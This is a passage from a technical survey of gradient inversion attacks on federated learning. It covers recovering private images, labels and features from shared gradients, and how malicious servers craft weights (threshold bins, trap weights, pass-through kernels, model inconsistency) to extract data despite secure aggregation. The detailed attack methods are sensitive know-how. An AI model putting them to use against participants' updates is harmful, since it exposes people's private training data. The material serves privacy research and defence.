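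The attack tolerates noise and local training steps about as well as its predecessor. With 4,000 units, it succeeded on 92% of updates from participants who trained for 15 epochs on 150 images in batches of 30, although any reconstruction above 25 dB counted as a success in that test.

*SPEAR++* still requires a fully connected layer with a bias and a ReLU, independent images and signals, and a layer much wider than the batch. With 1,000 units, an attack that subtracts images one after another works on larger batches, recovering two thirds of the images in CIFAR-10 batches of 128. But that attack depends on units that respond only to unusual images, while *SPEAR++* works best with units that are active about half the time.

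An attacker can also use the low rank without any zeros, but the reconstruction is then inexact. Bouros and Liavas run gradient matching with a penalty on images that lie outside the directions the gradient spans. On batches of 128 TinyImageNet pictures with leaky ReLU, this lowered LPIPS to 0.09, from 0.41 with the attack of Geiping and colleagues. With ordinary ReLU, LPIPS fell only from 0.73 to 0.66, because at most ten units were active in the second layer. A layer with fewer active units than images doesn't reveal all the directions that the batch spans.

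### Why the patches of a convolution do not separate

A convolution's gradient has the same form, ∇W = ΔUᵀ, with patches in place of images. The method for separating a batch can separate these patches only if there are no more of them than the layer has outputs, and no more than each patch has values. A batch of B images supplies BP patches, but the layer has only F outputs, and each patch has only CK² values. In LeNet's first layer, a single image supplies 256 patches, which exceeds both the 12 filters and the 75 values that each filter covers.

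Zeros in Lq then no longer indicate a real patch. In a wide fully connected layer, the columns of L span only a few of the many available dimensions, so a vector Lq with many zeros is rare and almost certainly comes from a real image. But with 12 filters and at least 12 independent patches, L has 12 rows and 12 independent columns, so Lq can equal any list of 12 numbers. An attacker can choose q to produce 11 zeros and one non-zero entry, and the result has no connection to any patch.

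Attacks on language models have the same limit. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that tests whether a candidate token (a word or part of a word) lies in the span of the first layer's gradient. Once the batch has as many tokens as the layer has dimensions, every candidate passes the test.

A second difficulty would remain even if the attacker knew all the signals. By the argument behind Pan and colleagues' limit, many sets of patches share the same gradient when there are more patches than filters. In LeNet's first layer, the 256 patches can change in 63 × 244 = 15,372 independent ways without affecting any pre-activation or the kernel's gradient. These changes are ruled out only because the patches come from one picture. The patches have 19,200 entries but only 3,072 pixels behind them, which adds 16,128 equations. That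 is 756 more than the number of independent changes, the same surplus found earlier by counting the layer's equations directly. To use the overlaps between patches, though, the attacker has to know where each patch belongs, and separation would return the patches in no particular order.

Subtracting patches one after another fails for a different reason. If a filter is on at only one position in the whole batch, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the patch, and the bias gradient is the signal at that filter. But other filters are on at the same position, and the attacker can't subtract the patch from their gradients without knowing their signals there. An attacker who has a whole image can compute every signal by running the image through the network, but a single patch is not enough because the signals depend on the rest of the image.

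Some convolutions do have few enough patches. For 224×224 photographs, the last convolutions of a ResNet-18 have 512 filters and 49 positions, so up to ten images satisfy the size requirement. But batch normalisation sits between the convolution and the ReLU there, and it removes the zeros because it mixes the signals of a whole channel in the backward pass. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but its last convolutions have 196 positions for 512 filters, far above the ratio at which *SPEAR++* has worked. In either network the attacker would recover patches of abstract features, which the fully connected layer that follows may reveal more easily.

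Separating pixels would take an unusual first layer with large patches, since adding filters doesn't help once there are more patches than values in a patch. Non-overlapping squares of 16×16 pixels, as in a vision transformer, give 196 patches of 768 values. A vision transformer has no ReLU directly after this layer, so its signals contain no zeros to exploit. The results for *SPEAR++* suggest that an attacker could separate most or all of the patches of one photograph if a network had about 4,000 filters of this size, with biases, and a ReLU directly after them. Patches of plain sky might still make the attack fail, because they are nearly multiples of one another and so not independent.

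Recent attacks bypass the convolutional layers. Bouros and Liavas state that their constraints apply only to fully connected layers, and in a convolutional network they begin at the first such layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks that start with a convolution to future work. Eltaras and colleagues tested small batches on a convolutional network, but it was LeNet-ex, the version of LeNet with extra filters.

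Gradient constraints help less as the batch grows, because the participant sends only the sum of the images' gradients. For eight images, LeNet's first layer has 24,576 unknown pixel values but still only 900 gradient constraints. The number of weight constraints grows with the batch, and each one concerns a single image. An attacker who can separate the images at a later layer can therefore work backward from that layer to the pixels one image at a time.

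Pan and colleagues extend their attack to convolutional networks by using exclusive units in the fully connected classifier to recover each image's features, then searching for an image that produces those features. They use the classifier because a convolutional filter's gradient sums over all positions. On batches of eight photographs of skin lesions, the attack reached 24.9 dB on both LeNet-5 and AlexNet and 28.1 dB on VGG-13, compared with 16 to 17 dB for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. On ImageNet it reached between 12.8 and 19.5 dB. The labels were correct throughout, so the weaker reconstructions are probably due to the difficulty of recovering pixels from features.

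## Labels and features from the last layers

Gradient matching works better when the attacker knows the labels, and in many of the tests described so far the attacker was given them. An attacker without the labels can often read them from the gradient, because almost every image classifier ends in a fully connected layer with one output per class, and this layer's gradient depends on the label in a simple way. For a batch, the gradient of a fully connected layer also mixes the features that earlier layers computed from each image. An attacker who separates these features can use them to work back towards the pixels.

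### The sign of a row

Let h be the last layer's input, the list of features, and z_c its output for class c. The network turns these outputs into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = e^(z_c) ÷ (the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k).

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_t, where t is the true class. Substituting the softmax gives

L = −z_t + log(the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k).

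The derivative of the second term with respect to z_c is p_c. The first term adds −1 if c is the true class and nothing otherwise. The output signal is therefore p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and row c of the weight gradient is

(p_c − y_c) h.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the signal is negative for the true class and positive for every other class. If the features come from a ReLU, none of them is negative, even after average pooling. So for a single image, only the true class has a row with negative entries. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) turned this observation into an attack in *iDLG*.

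The table shows a network with three classes and three features. The fourth column uses features from a ReLU, and the fifth uses features from a leaky ReLU.

| Class | Probability | Signal | Row if h = (2, 0, 1) | Row if h = (0.5, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.4, 0.2) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.25, −1, 0.5) |
| 3 (true) | 0.3 | −0.7 | (−1.4, 0, −0.7) | (−0.35, 1.4, −0.7) |

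The network assigns class 2 the highest probability, but the ReLU rows still reveal that the label is class 3. The rule works at any stage of training and whether or not the prediction is correct.

Zhao and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three datasets with randomly initialised LeNets. Their rule found every label. DLG, which searches for the label and the image together, found 89.9% of the labels for handwritten digits, 83.3% for CIFAR-100 and 79.1% for a collection of faces of 5,749 people. Knowing the label also made the search for the image more reliable.

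The sign rule fails for the leaky ReLU, whose features can be negative. In the last column, every row contains both signs. Adding up each row's entries is misleading, because the sums are −0.1, −0.25 and 0.35, and only the true class has a positive sum. GELU features can also be negative.

If the last layer has a bias, the attacker can ignore the features, because the bias gradient is the list of signals, (0.2, 0.5, −0.7). Without a bias, the attacker can compare rows. The inner product of rows i and j is

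(p_i − y_i)(p_j − y_j) ‖h‖²,

which is positive for two wrong classes and negative if one of them is the true class. In the last column, the product is 0.525 for rows 1 and 2, −0.735 for rows 1 and 3, and −1.84 for rows 2 and 3. Only row 3 has a negative product with both of the others. This test needs at least three classes, since with two there is only one product and it is always negative.

### Soft labels

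Some participants train with soft labels, which divide the label among several classes. Label smoothing, for example, might assign 0.9 to the true class and 0.05 to each of two others. The signal is still p_c − y_c, but it is negative for any class whose predicted probability is lower than its share of the label. In this example, a wrong class with a share of 0.05 and a predicted probability of 0.02 has a signal of −0.03, so a negative sign no longer identifies the true class.

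For a single image, a bias in the last layer again lets the attacker recover the full label. The attacker recovers h by division, runs it through the last layer to get the probabilities, and subtracts the bias gradient from them. With the smoothed label, the bias gradient in the example would be (0.15, 0.45, −0.6), and subtracting it from the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives the label (0.05, 0.05, 0.9).

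*Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) deals with a last layer that has no bias. Each row of the gradient is a scaled copy of the features, so label recovery reduces to a search for one number, the scale. Any trial scale gives the attacker a full set of features, probabilities and label entries. The trial label entries always add up to one because the signals add up to zero, so their sum cannot identify the right scale. The attacker needs to know something else about the label, such as that smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same value.

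### Labels in a batch

For a batch, row c of the gradient is the average of (p_c⁽ⁿ⁾ − y_c⁽ⁿ⁾) h⁽ⁿ⁾ over the images. With ordinary labels and ReLU features, an image can make a negative contribution only to the row of its own class. A negative entry in row c therefore proves that the batch contains at least one image of class c. The reverse does not hold, because positive contributions from other images can outweigh the negative one.

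Suppose one image belongs to class c and has a signal of −0.3 at class c and features (3, 0, 0). A second image belongs to another class and has a signal of 0.4 at class c and features (0, 2, 2). The averaged row for class c is (−0.45, 0.4, 0.4). Its sum is positive, so the sum doesn't reveal the label, but its smallest entry is still negative because only the first image activates the first feature.

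In their GradInversion attack, Yin and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by the smallest entry in each row and selected as many classes as there were images. They tested this rule on 10,000 ImageNet training images, in batches without repeated labels, and compared it with ranking by the sum of each row.

| Batch size | Labels found from the sum | Labels found from the minimum |
|---|---|---|
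| 8 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| 64 | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| 96 | 80.5% | 97.9% |

If each image were equally likely to belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about two thirds of batches of 48 images would contain a repeated label, although Yin and colleagues argue that repeats are rare when the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, every batch of more than ten images contains a repeat. The rule can't find the second copy of a label, so it returns a wrong class in its place.

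### Counting repeated labels

To handle repeats, the attacker has to estimate how many images each class has. If N_c is the number of images of class c in a batch of B, the bias gradient gives

N_c = p_c⁽¹⁾ + p_c⁽²⁾ + … + p_c⁽ᴮ⁾ − B ∂L/∂b_c.

The attacker does not know the probabilities, but an untrained network gives every class a similar probability. With ten classes and a batch of 20, the probabilities for each class add up to about 2. A bias gradient of −0.15 then means 2 + 20 × 0.15 = 5 images of that class, and a bias gradient of 0.1 means none.

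Training makes this estimate inaccurate. Suppose the network has learned to assign those five images a probability of 0.98 for their own class, and the other images almost zero probability for that class. The bias gradient for that class is then only −0.005, and the formula for an untrained network gives 2.1 images instead of five. For a class with no images, it gives 2. The attacker would conclude that the batch contains about two images of every class.

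*User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) presented LLG, which uses both the direction and the size of the gradients. ZLG (2021) and iLRG (2023) also handle repeated labels. Chen and Vikalo made the most recent direct comparison of these methods in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), testing them against their own method, RLU.

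RLU estimates the probabilities instead of assuming they are equal. The attacker runs a small set of labelled images through the network and, for each class of image, averages the probability the network assigns to every other class. With these averages, the attacker can use the bias gradient to write linear equations for the number of images of each class in the batch. The attacker solves them by least squares, requiring that no count is negative and that the counts add up to the batch size. If the participant trains for several epochs (passes through its data), the averages change during training, so the attacker simulates the change and adjusts the counts until the simulation fits the final model.

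The table gives the share of labels each method recovered from networks that were untrained when the participant received them. LLG+ and ZLG+ are versions of LLG and ZLG that use the same labelled images as RLU. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Every batch has more images than the dataset has classes, so labels must repeat.

| Network and activation | Images and batch size | Local epochs | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iLRG | RLU |
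|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, ReLU | SVHN, 32 | 1 | 98.4% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| LeNet-5, tanh | SVHN, 32 | 1 | 6.3% | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, ReLU | CIFAR-100, 256 | 1 | 93.2% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| VGG-16, ReLU | CIFAR-100, 256 | 10 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| VGG-16, ReLU | CIFAR-10, 64 | 10 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 71.7% | 94.6% |

LLG+ nearly always fails with tanh because it assumes that the features are non-negative.

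All the methods got worse as the network learned. Once the network reached 90% training accuracy, RLU recovered 76% of the labels on SVHN, 83% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100, and iLRG recovered 59%, 66% and 49%. (The paper's text attributes the higher figures to iLRG, but the gaps it reports between the two methods would then put RLU above 100% on CIFAR-10.) Chen and Vikalo explain that the gradients of an accurate network are very small, so a little noise causes a large error in the counts.

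Their results include an exception to their claim that RLU consistently outperforms the other methods. When they divided CIFAR-10 almost evenly among the participants, LLG+ and ZLG+ recovered about 94% of the labels and RLU 93%. RLU's advantage appeared when each participant held mostly a few classes. In the most uneven division, it recovered 96%, while LLG+ recovered 77%, ZLG+ 75% and iLRG 45%. This advantage matters because uneven data is common in federated learning. RLU needs labelled images similar to the participant's, but reducing them from 100 to five per class lowered the share of labels recovered by at most about three percentage points.

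An attacker who has already isolated an image exactly does not need to count the labels in the batch to find that image's label. The peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tests each possible label using only the first-layer units that isolate the image, so repeated labels elsewhere in the batch do not affect the test. Two labels are indistinguishable only if they would affect all of these units identically.

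Hiding the last layer's gradient may not protect the labels either. *GDBR* (2024) describes an attack on participants who encrypt part of their gradient. The attack estimates the features and probabilities, then calculates the average signals of successive layers up to the last. The calculation assumes that the features vary little between the images of a batch.

### Features from the rows of single classes

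In their 2025 extension of R-CONV, Eltaras and colleagues recover features from a batch by dividing the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, one class at a time. They assume that a single image dominates each class's row, so the quotient is approximately that image's features. They then reconstruct the pixels from each set of features using weight constraints, which requires invertible activations throughout the network.

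On CIFAR-100 with LeNet-ex, the method recovered all images from a batch of eight, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48. Repeated labels probably explain most of the failures. If two images share a class, both have large negative signals in its row, and the division returns a mixture of their features. In random batches of these sizes from 100 equally common classes, an average of 7.5, 13.8, 23.4 and 29.9 images would have a label that no other image shares, close to the numbers recovered.

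The assumption can also fail when every label is different. Suppose an untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01. In a batch of 48, the image that belongs to a class has a signal of −0.99 there, and the other 47 images together have signals of 0.47. If h is the features of the first image and h̄ the average features of the others, the division returns about

1.9h − 0.9h̄.

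With a batch of eight, the result is 1.08h − 0.08h̄, which is much closer to h. With a batch of 100 images, one per class, the signals cancel, so the division is impossible.

A confident network assigns much smaller probabilities to most wrong classes, which reduces this mixing, but it also shrinks the signal from images it classifies correctly. If it assigns an image a probability of 0.99 for its own class, the image's signal for that class is only −0.01. A second image that the network partly mistakes for this class might have a signal of 0.02. The division then returns twice the second image's features minus the first's, so the wrong image dominates the result.

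The method produces one candidate for each class. For a class with no images in the batch, the candidate is an average of the features of several images. An attacker who has recovered the labels can keep only the candidates for classes with exactly one image.

### Separating the features together

Other attacks separate all the features at once, usually at the first fully connected layer after the convolutions. They treat the fully connected layers as a small network that takes the features as its inputs. A convolution has an input for each position in an image, but this layer has only one per image, so a batch of 16 images gives 16 unknown lists of features to separate.

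Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues introduced the Cocktail Party Attack in 2023. It is named after the problem of picking out individual voices at a party using several microphones that each record a different mixture. The rows of the gradient are like the microphone recordings, and the layer's inputs are like the voices. The attack uses independent component analysis, which relies on a mixture of independent signals usually looking more like a bell curve than the signals do. For example, if two coins each show 0 or 1 with equal probability, their average is most often 0.5, a value that neither coin can show.

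The attack searches for combinations of gradient rows whose values are as far from normally distributed as possible, and keeps the combinations uncorrelated to avoid finding the same input repeatedly. For features that come from a ReLU, it also searches for values that are non-negative and mostly zero. It does not need labels or exact zeros in the output signals, so the layer it attacks does not have to be followed by a ReLU. In Bouros and Liavas's tests on fully connected layers, it found more distinct images than their own attacks at small batch sizes, but the images were less accurate.

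In November 2026, Bouros and Liavas added a geometric constraint. After the division, the mixing weights add up to one, so each result is an affine combination of the layer's inputs. In the two-input example from the beginning, the division returned (0.32, 0.74, 0.46) and (−0.7, 2.1, 0.8), which both lie on the straight line through the private inputs, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The attacker can draw this line through the two results without knowing the inputs, and then only has to find where on the line the inputs lie.

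If the attacker used only the undivided rows, the inputs could lie anywhere on the plane through the origin that contains this line. A brighter or darker copy of an input would also satisfy that linear constraint, but generally not the affine one. For a batch of B independent inputs, the affine constraint reduces the unknowns per input from B to B − 1, which halves them for two images but only lowers them from 64 to 63 for a batch of 64.

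Bouros and Liavas attack a convolutional network by searching for features that satisfy one of these constraints and reproduce the gradients of the fully connected layers. They tested this on a trained VGG-16 with ImageNet images, averaging over five batches of each size. The table shows the cosine similarity between the recovered and true features, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The linear and affine rows are for the version that considers only features that satisfy the constraint exactly.

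| Attack | Labels | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail Party | Not used | 0.948 | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| Linear | Unknown | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| Affine | Unknown | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.792 | 0.678 | 0.622 |
| Linear | Known | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| Affine | Known | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.723 |

Without labels, the affine constraint improved on the linear one at batch sizes of 16 and 32 and made almost no difference at larger sizes. It beat the Cocktail Party Attack only at 16. With known labels, the linear constraint did much better at batch sizes of 32 and above. Bouros and Liavas leave open why the affine constraint helps only in some settings.

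Knowing the labels mattered far more than the choice of constraint. For batches of 64, knowing them raised the linear attack's similarity from 0.791 to 0.991. An attacker might have most of the labels, since the minimum rule found 98.8% of labels on another trained ImageNet network, in batches of the same size with no repeated labels.

Searching for more images than the batch contained also helped. When the attacker assumed a batch size of 32 instead of the true 16, the linear attack reached 0.999 without labels, the affine attack 0.991 and the Cocktail Party Attack 0.975. The searches often find the same image twice, so searching for extra images makes it less likely that another is missed. These scores count only the best 16 results, so they apply only if the attacker can recognise and discard the rest. For batches of 64 or more, the Cocktail Party Attack remained the best without labels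 even when the attacker overestimated the batch size for every attack.

### From features to pictures

After separating the features, the attacker searches for images that produce them, a second stage called feature inversion. The search now matches each dummy image to the features recovered for one private image, in addition to matching the gradient of the whole batch. Pan and colleagues' attack on convolutional networks has the same two stages but finds the features through exclusive units.

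Dimitrov and colleagues tested how much the final pictures improve when the features are recovered more accurately. They attacked ten batches of 16 ImageNet pictures on a trained VGG-16, whose first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs. They recovered the features with either the Cocktail Party Attack or *SPEAR*, which uses the zeros that the ReLU after this layer creates in the signals. Both attacks then used the same second stage, which included the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues.

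| Source of the features | Feature similarity | LPIPS of the final images |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient matching alone) | – | 0.562 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.939 | 0.388 |
| *SPEAR* | 0.984 | 0.362 |

The Cocktail Party Attack's features lowered LPIPS by 0.174 compared with gradient matching alone. SPEAR reduced the angle between the recovered and true features from about 20 to 10 degrees, but lowered LPIPS by only another 0.026. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the second stage, in which the attacker works back through the convolutional layers.

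One reason to expect this is that a 224×224 colour photograph has six times as many pixel values as there are features entering VGG-16's head, and many of those features are zero. Even perfectly recovered features would leave most of the pixel values undetermined. The attacker has to get the missing information from the gradients of the convolutions, which mix all 16 images and all their positions, or from assumptions about what photographs look like.

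The comparison cannot separate this loss of information from failures of the search. A run that started from the true features would show how low LPIPS can go with this second stage, but Dimitrov and colleagues did not include one. Ten batches is also a small sample for judging a difference of only 0.026.

Networks that pool before the last layer give the attacker even less information. A ResNet-50 reduces each photograph to 2,048 channel averages, one for every 74 pixel values. These averages may reveal what the photograph shows, but they provide far too few equations to reconstruct it.

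## Servers that choose the weights

A passive attacker can isolate an image only if some unit happens to be on for that image alone. A malicious server can arrange this, because the weights and biases it sends out determine which images switch on which units. It can also set the convolutions to pass the image unchanged to a fully connected layer.

### Sorting images by a score

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) inserts a fully connected ReLU layer in which every unit has the same weights. All the units therefore compute the same score for an image, such as its average brightness, and only their biases differ. Unit i has bias −c_i, so it is on when the score exceeds the threshold c_i.

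In this example, three images of two pixels each, A = (0.1, 0.3), B = (0.6, 0.3) and C = (0.5, 0.9), have average brightness 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7 respectively. The thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A, B and C have signals of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 respectively at every unit they switch on.

| Unit | Threshold | Images that switch it on | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | A, B, C | (0.08, 0.27) | 0.5 |
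| 2 | 0.3 | B, C | (0.04, 0.15) | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | C | (0.10, 0.18) | 0.2 |

Dividing the third row by its bias gradient gives C. The other two rows mix gradients from more than one image, but row 1 minus row 2 contains only the images that score between 0.1 and 0.3. That difference is (0.04, 0.12) for the weights and 0.4 for the biases, and dividing the first by the second gives A. Row 2 minus row 3 is (−0.06, −0.03) and −0.1, which gives B in the same way.

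The subtraction works only if each image has the same signal at neighbouring units. If C had a signal of 0.3 at unit 2 and 0.2 at unit 3, part of C would remain in the second difference, and the bias gradients would cancel to zero. Fowl and colleagues prevent this by making the next layer treat all the units alike, for example by averaging their outputs.

Two images whose scores fall between the same pair of thresholds stay mixed. The server therefore spaces the thresholds so that an image's score is equally likely to fall into any of the k bins between them. To do this, the server needs to know how the score is distributed, but not what the images look like. Fowl and colleagues got a close estimate of the brightness distribution from 0.1% of ImageNet.

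They calculate that 156 bins would isolate just over half of a batch of 64 images. Their formula treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely, which overestimates how often images share a bin. If each image falls into a random bin independently of the others, its chance of being alone is (155/156)⁶³, or 67%.

They placed 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. Reconstructions averaged 76 dB, and 66% were closer to their own original than to any other image of the same class. Scoring the images by a cosine wave instead of brightness raised these figures to 100 dB and 80%. The gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues identified 6% of the images in the same setting without the extra layer.

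The risk remains with larger batches. If each of n images falls into a narrow bin with probability 1/n, the bin contains exactly one image about 37% of the time, however large n is. Fowl and colleagues used such a bin to extract one photograph, to machine precision, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. The photograph showed a minibus, and they blanked out its licence plate before publishing. The attack needs two units, which add about 1% to the parameters of a ResNet-18.

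Each local training step shifts the thresholds, which makes the subtraction less reliable. For this case, Fowl and colleagues replace the ReLU with a function that is also flat above 1. Each unit then passes back a gradient only for images inside its own bin, so no subtraction is needed. They still identified 70% of 64 images spread over eight local steps.

### Rows that rarely switch on

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, give every unit different weights, which they call trap weights. For each unit, the server sets half of the weights to random negative numbers. It multiplies these numbers by −s, where s is slightly below 1, and distributes the results over the other half. The negative weights outweigh the positive ones, so most images with pixel values between 0 and 1 leave the unit off. Because each unit's weights are random, different images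 tend to activate different units. The attacker needs only the ordinary division by the bias gradient, and the next layer can have any weights.

The downward pull adds up over all the pixels, while random differences partly cancel, so larger images need an s closer to 1. The table shows the share of a batch of 100 images that Boenisch and colleagues extracted exactly from a layer of 1,000 units.

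| Images | Best s | Random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 22% | 46% |

Extraction works well only when s is in a narrow range. On CIFAR-10, the share of images extracted fell to 8% at s = 0.90, where few units were on, and to under 1% at 0.98, where nearly every unit mixed several images. The server can tune s on similar public data. A value tuned on CIFAR-10 was also the best for CIFAR-100, but on house numbers it extracted only 26% of the images, compared with 40% for the best value and 22% for random weights.

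Threshold bins use the units more efficiently than trap rows because they divide the images along one scale, while two trap rows may activate for the same image. Boenisch and colleagues found that Fowl and colleagues' layer needed only about 400, 200 and 150 bins to match these three results. But the bins' identical rows are much easier to notice than random ones.

### Carrying an image through convolutions

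Both methods recover the input of a fully connected layer, but in an image network several convolutions usually come before that layer. Boenisch and colleagues set the weights of these convolutions so that they copy their input. A 3×3 kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere does this if the stride and padding are both 1. Because a convolution uses the same weights at every position, one such kernel copies a whole channel. A colour image therefore needs three of these filters per layer. The remaining filters can be random, as long as those in the last convolution produce negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero.

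A stride of 2 makes each filter skip three of every four pixels. To keep every pixel, the server needs four filters per channel, each with its 1 in a different place. This is the same requirement as Qian and colleagues' rule that the layer must have at least as many outputs as inputs. LeNet's first layer has enough filters, but its second has only a quarter of the filters it needs, so at most a quarter of the pixel values get through.

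Pooling discards information that the choice of weights cannot restore. When Boenisch and colleagues attacked a small VGG and a ResNet-20, the images they extracted had visibly lower resolution. In a ResNet, the server can leave most convolutions unchanged, because the skip connections carry the image if the layers they bypass contribute zero. But in a standard ResNet-18, the final average pooling passes only 512 numbers to the single fully connected layer, whatever the kernels are. Fowl and colleagues avoid this by inserting their layer before the pooling, which changes the architecture.

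ReLU copies a value only if it is not negative, and many networks first centre the pixel values around zero. *ARES* therefore presents pass-through kernels as limited to non-negative inputs. Fowl and colleagues had already mentioned using the biases to shift the values and avoid this limit. A bias of 3 in the first layer turns −2 into 1, which passes through every later ReLU unchanged, and the attacker subtracts 3 at the end.

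Local training damages the copying because one step changes the zeros in the kernels, so neighbouring pixels begin to mix. On ImageNet, the distance between the originals and the images Boenisch and colleagues extracted rose from 0.0014 after one local epoch to 139 after two. But in fully connected networks, five epochs did not reduce the share of images they extracted.

### Keeping participants apart in a sum

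Averaging over many participants also makes trap weights much less effective. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of handwritten digits, the share of digits they could extract fell from 54% to 2%. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, forces such averaging by letting the server see only the sum of all the updates. The server can still influence that sum by sending different weights to different participants.

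*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how a server can isolate one target's gradient from the sum over all users. The server sends the target an ordinary model and sends everyone else a model whose gradient is zero, except in the output biases, whatever their data. With ReLU, the server can do this by giving the last hidden layer zero weights and negative biases, which keep all its units off. No gradient then reaches that layer or any earlier one. The output layer's input is also all zeros, so its weight gradient is zero and only its biases have a gradient. Apart from the entries for those biases, the sum is the target's own gradient.

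The attack does not break the cryptography, so a perfect protocol would not stop it, and neither would more participants. In a second, less conspicuous version, the server silences only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. It sets up the target's model so that these parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the target's batch has a certain property, such as containing a particular record.

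Gradient suppression exposes one participant per round. *LOKI* (2023) instead keeps the data of all participants separate within the sum. According to *ARES*, *LOKI* adds a convolutional layer and gives each participant a different set of pass-through kernels, with the other kernels set to zero. The fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for each channel. Each participant's images therefore affect only the columns for that participant's channels, where everyone else sends zeros.

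Suppose participant 1 has the image (0.2, 0.9) in channel 1, participant 2 has (0.8, 0.1) in channel 2, and their signals at some unit are 0.4 and −0.2. The summed row is (0.08, 0.36, −0.16, −0.02), with one image in each half. The bias gradient is the sum of both signals, 0.2, so dividing the row by it gives each image multiplied by an unknown number. The attacker can correct this by rescaling each image to the valid pixel range. Threshold bins separate multiple images from the same participant.

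The model must be larger when there are more participants. For colour images, 100 participants would require 300 kernels and a fully connected layer with 100 times as many inputs as for one participant.

### Recovering pixels from activations

*ARES*, from March 2026, uses only layers that the network already has. Its server gives the first convolution random kernels, sets the later convolutions to pass their input through, and turns the existing fully connected layer into threshold bins. The bins return each isolated image's activations, which are random mixtures of neighbouring pixels with negative results set to zero. Later ReLUs change nothing because their inputs are never negative, so the attacker has only one non-linear step to deal with.

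The attack then looks for the simplest image that fits these activations. It writes the image as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does, because a photograph needs few of them. If α is the list of their strengths and A the table that converts these strengths to pre-activations, the attacker searches for the α that minimises

‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μAα − μb‖₂,

where h is the list of activations, b contains the biases, and μ is a constant that makes a straight line approximate the ReLU. As in *SPEAR++*, the first term, a sum of absolute values, favours solutions with many zeros. For example, the equations α_1 + α_3 = 2 and α_2 + α_3 = 2 have infinitely many solutions, but (0, 0, 2) has the smallest such sum. Random kernels are useful here because they are unlikely to give two different sparse images nearly the same activations.

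The table gives the average PSNR in decibels on ImageNet. The network had two convolutions and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and the two older attacks used pass-through kernels.

| Attack | Batch of 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap weights | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Threshold bins | 16.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| *ARES* | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |

*ARES* and the threshold bins isolated almost the same share of images because they use the same bins. Their PSNRs differ because the ReLUs in the older attack removed the negative half of the centred pixel values. Shifting those values with a bias would probably have closed much of the gap. The averages combine nearly exact copies with failures, so 41.6 dB does not describe a typical image.

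Counting equations suggests that this network was easy to attack. Its first layer has 12 filters with stride 1, which gives four outputs for every pixel value of a colour image. If ReLU zeroes half of them, two equations per unknown remain, enough to solve for the image linearly without assuming anything about what photographs look like. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the paper states. The paper converts an error bound of 0.25 into at least 54 dB, which assumes pixel values up to 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same error bound guarantees only 6 dB.

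A harder test combined the attack with *LOKI*'s method, using ten participants with three kernels each. After the ReLU, each participant's kernels supply only about half as many equations as there are pixel values, so the sparsity assumption matters here. Reconstructions still averaged 53.7 dB with 320 images in total and 51.9 dB with 640. Ten participants need 30 kernels, but the first layer of the paper's standard network has 12, so this test presumably used a wider network.

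In fully connected networks, the attack uses the second layer to separate images that the first layer leaves mixed. This raised the share of recovered images by 11% for batches of 64 and 28% for batches of 256, compared with using bins in the first layer alone.

### Smooth activation functions

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not remove the leak, because the server also controls how large the pre-activations are. SiLU, for instance, has a slope of 0.07 at −1 but about −0.00000004 at −20. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 20 moves a pre-activation from −1 to −20, where SiLU behaves almost exactly like ReLU. *ARES* describes this workaround for SiLU and GELU.

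With batches of 32, the attack recovered 93% of images with SiLU, at an average of 94.7 dB. With ELU, which levels off at a negative constant for negative inputs, it recovered 97%, at 101 dB. For GELU, the paper reports only recovering a single image from its activations, at 82 dB, which tests the second half of the attack but not the separation of a batch.

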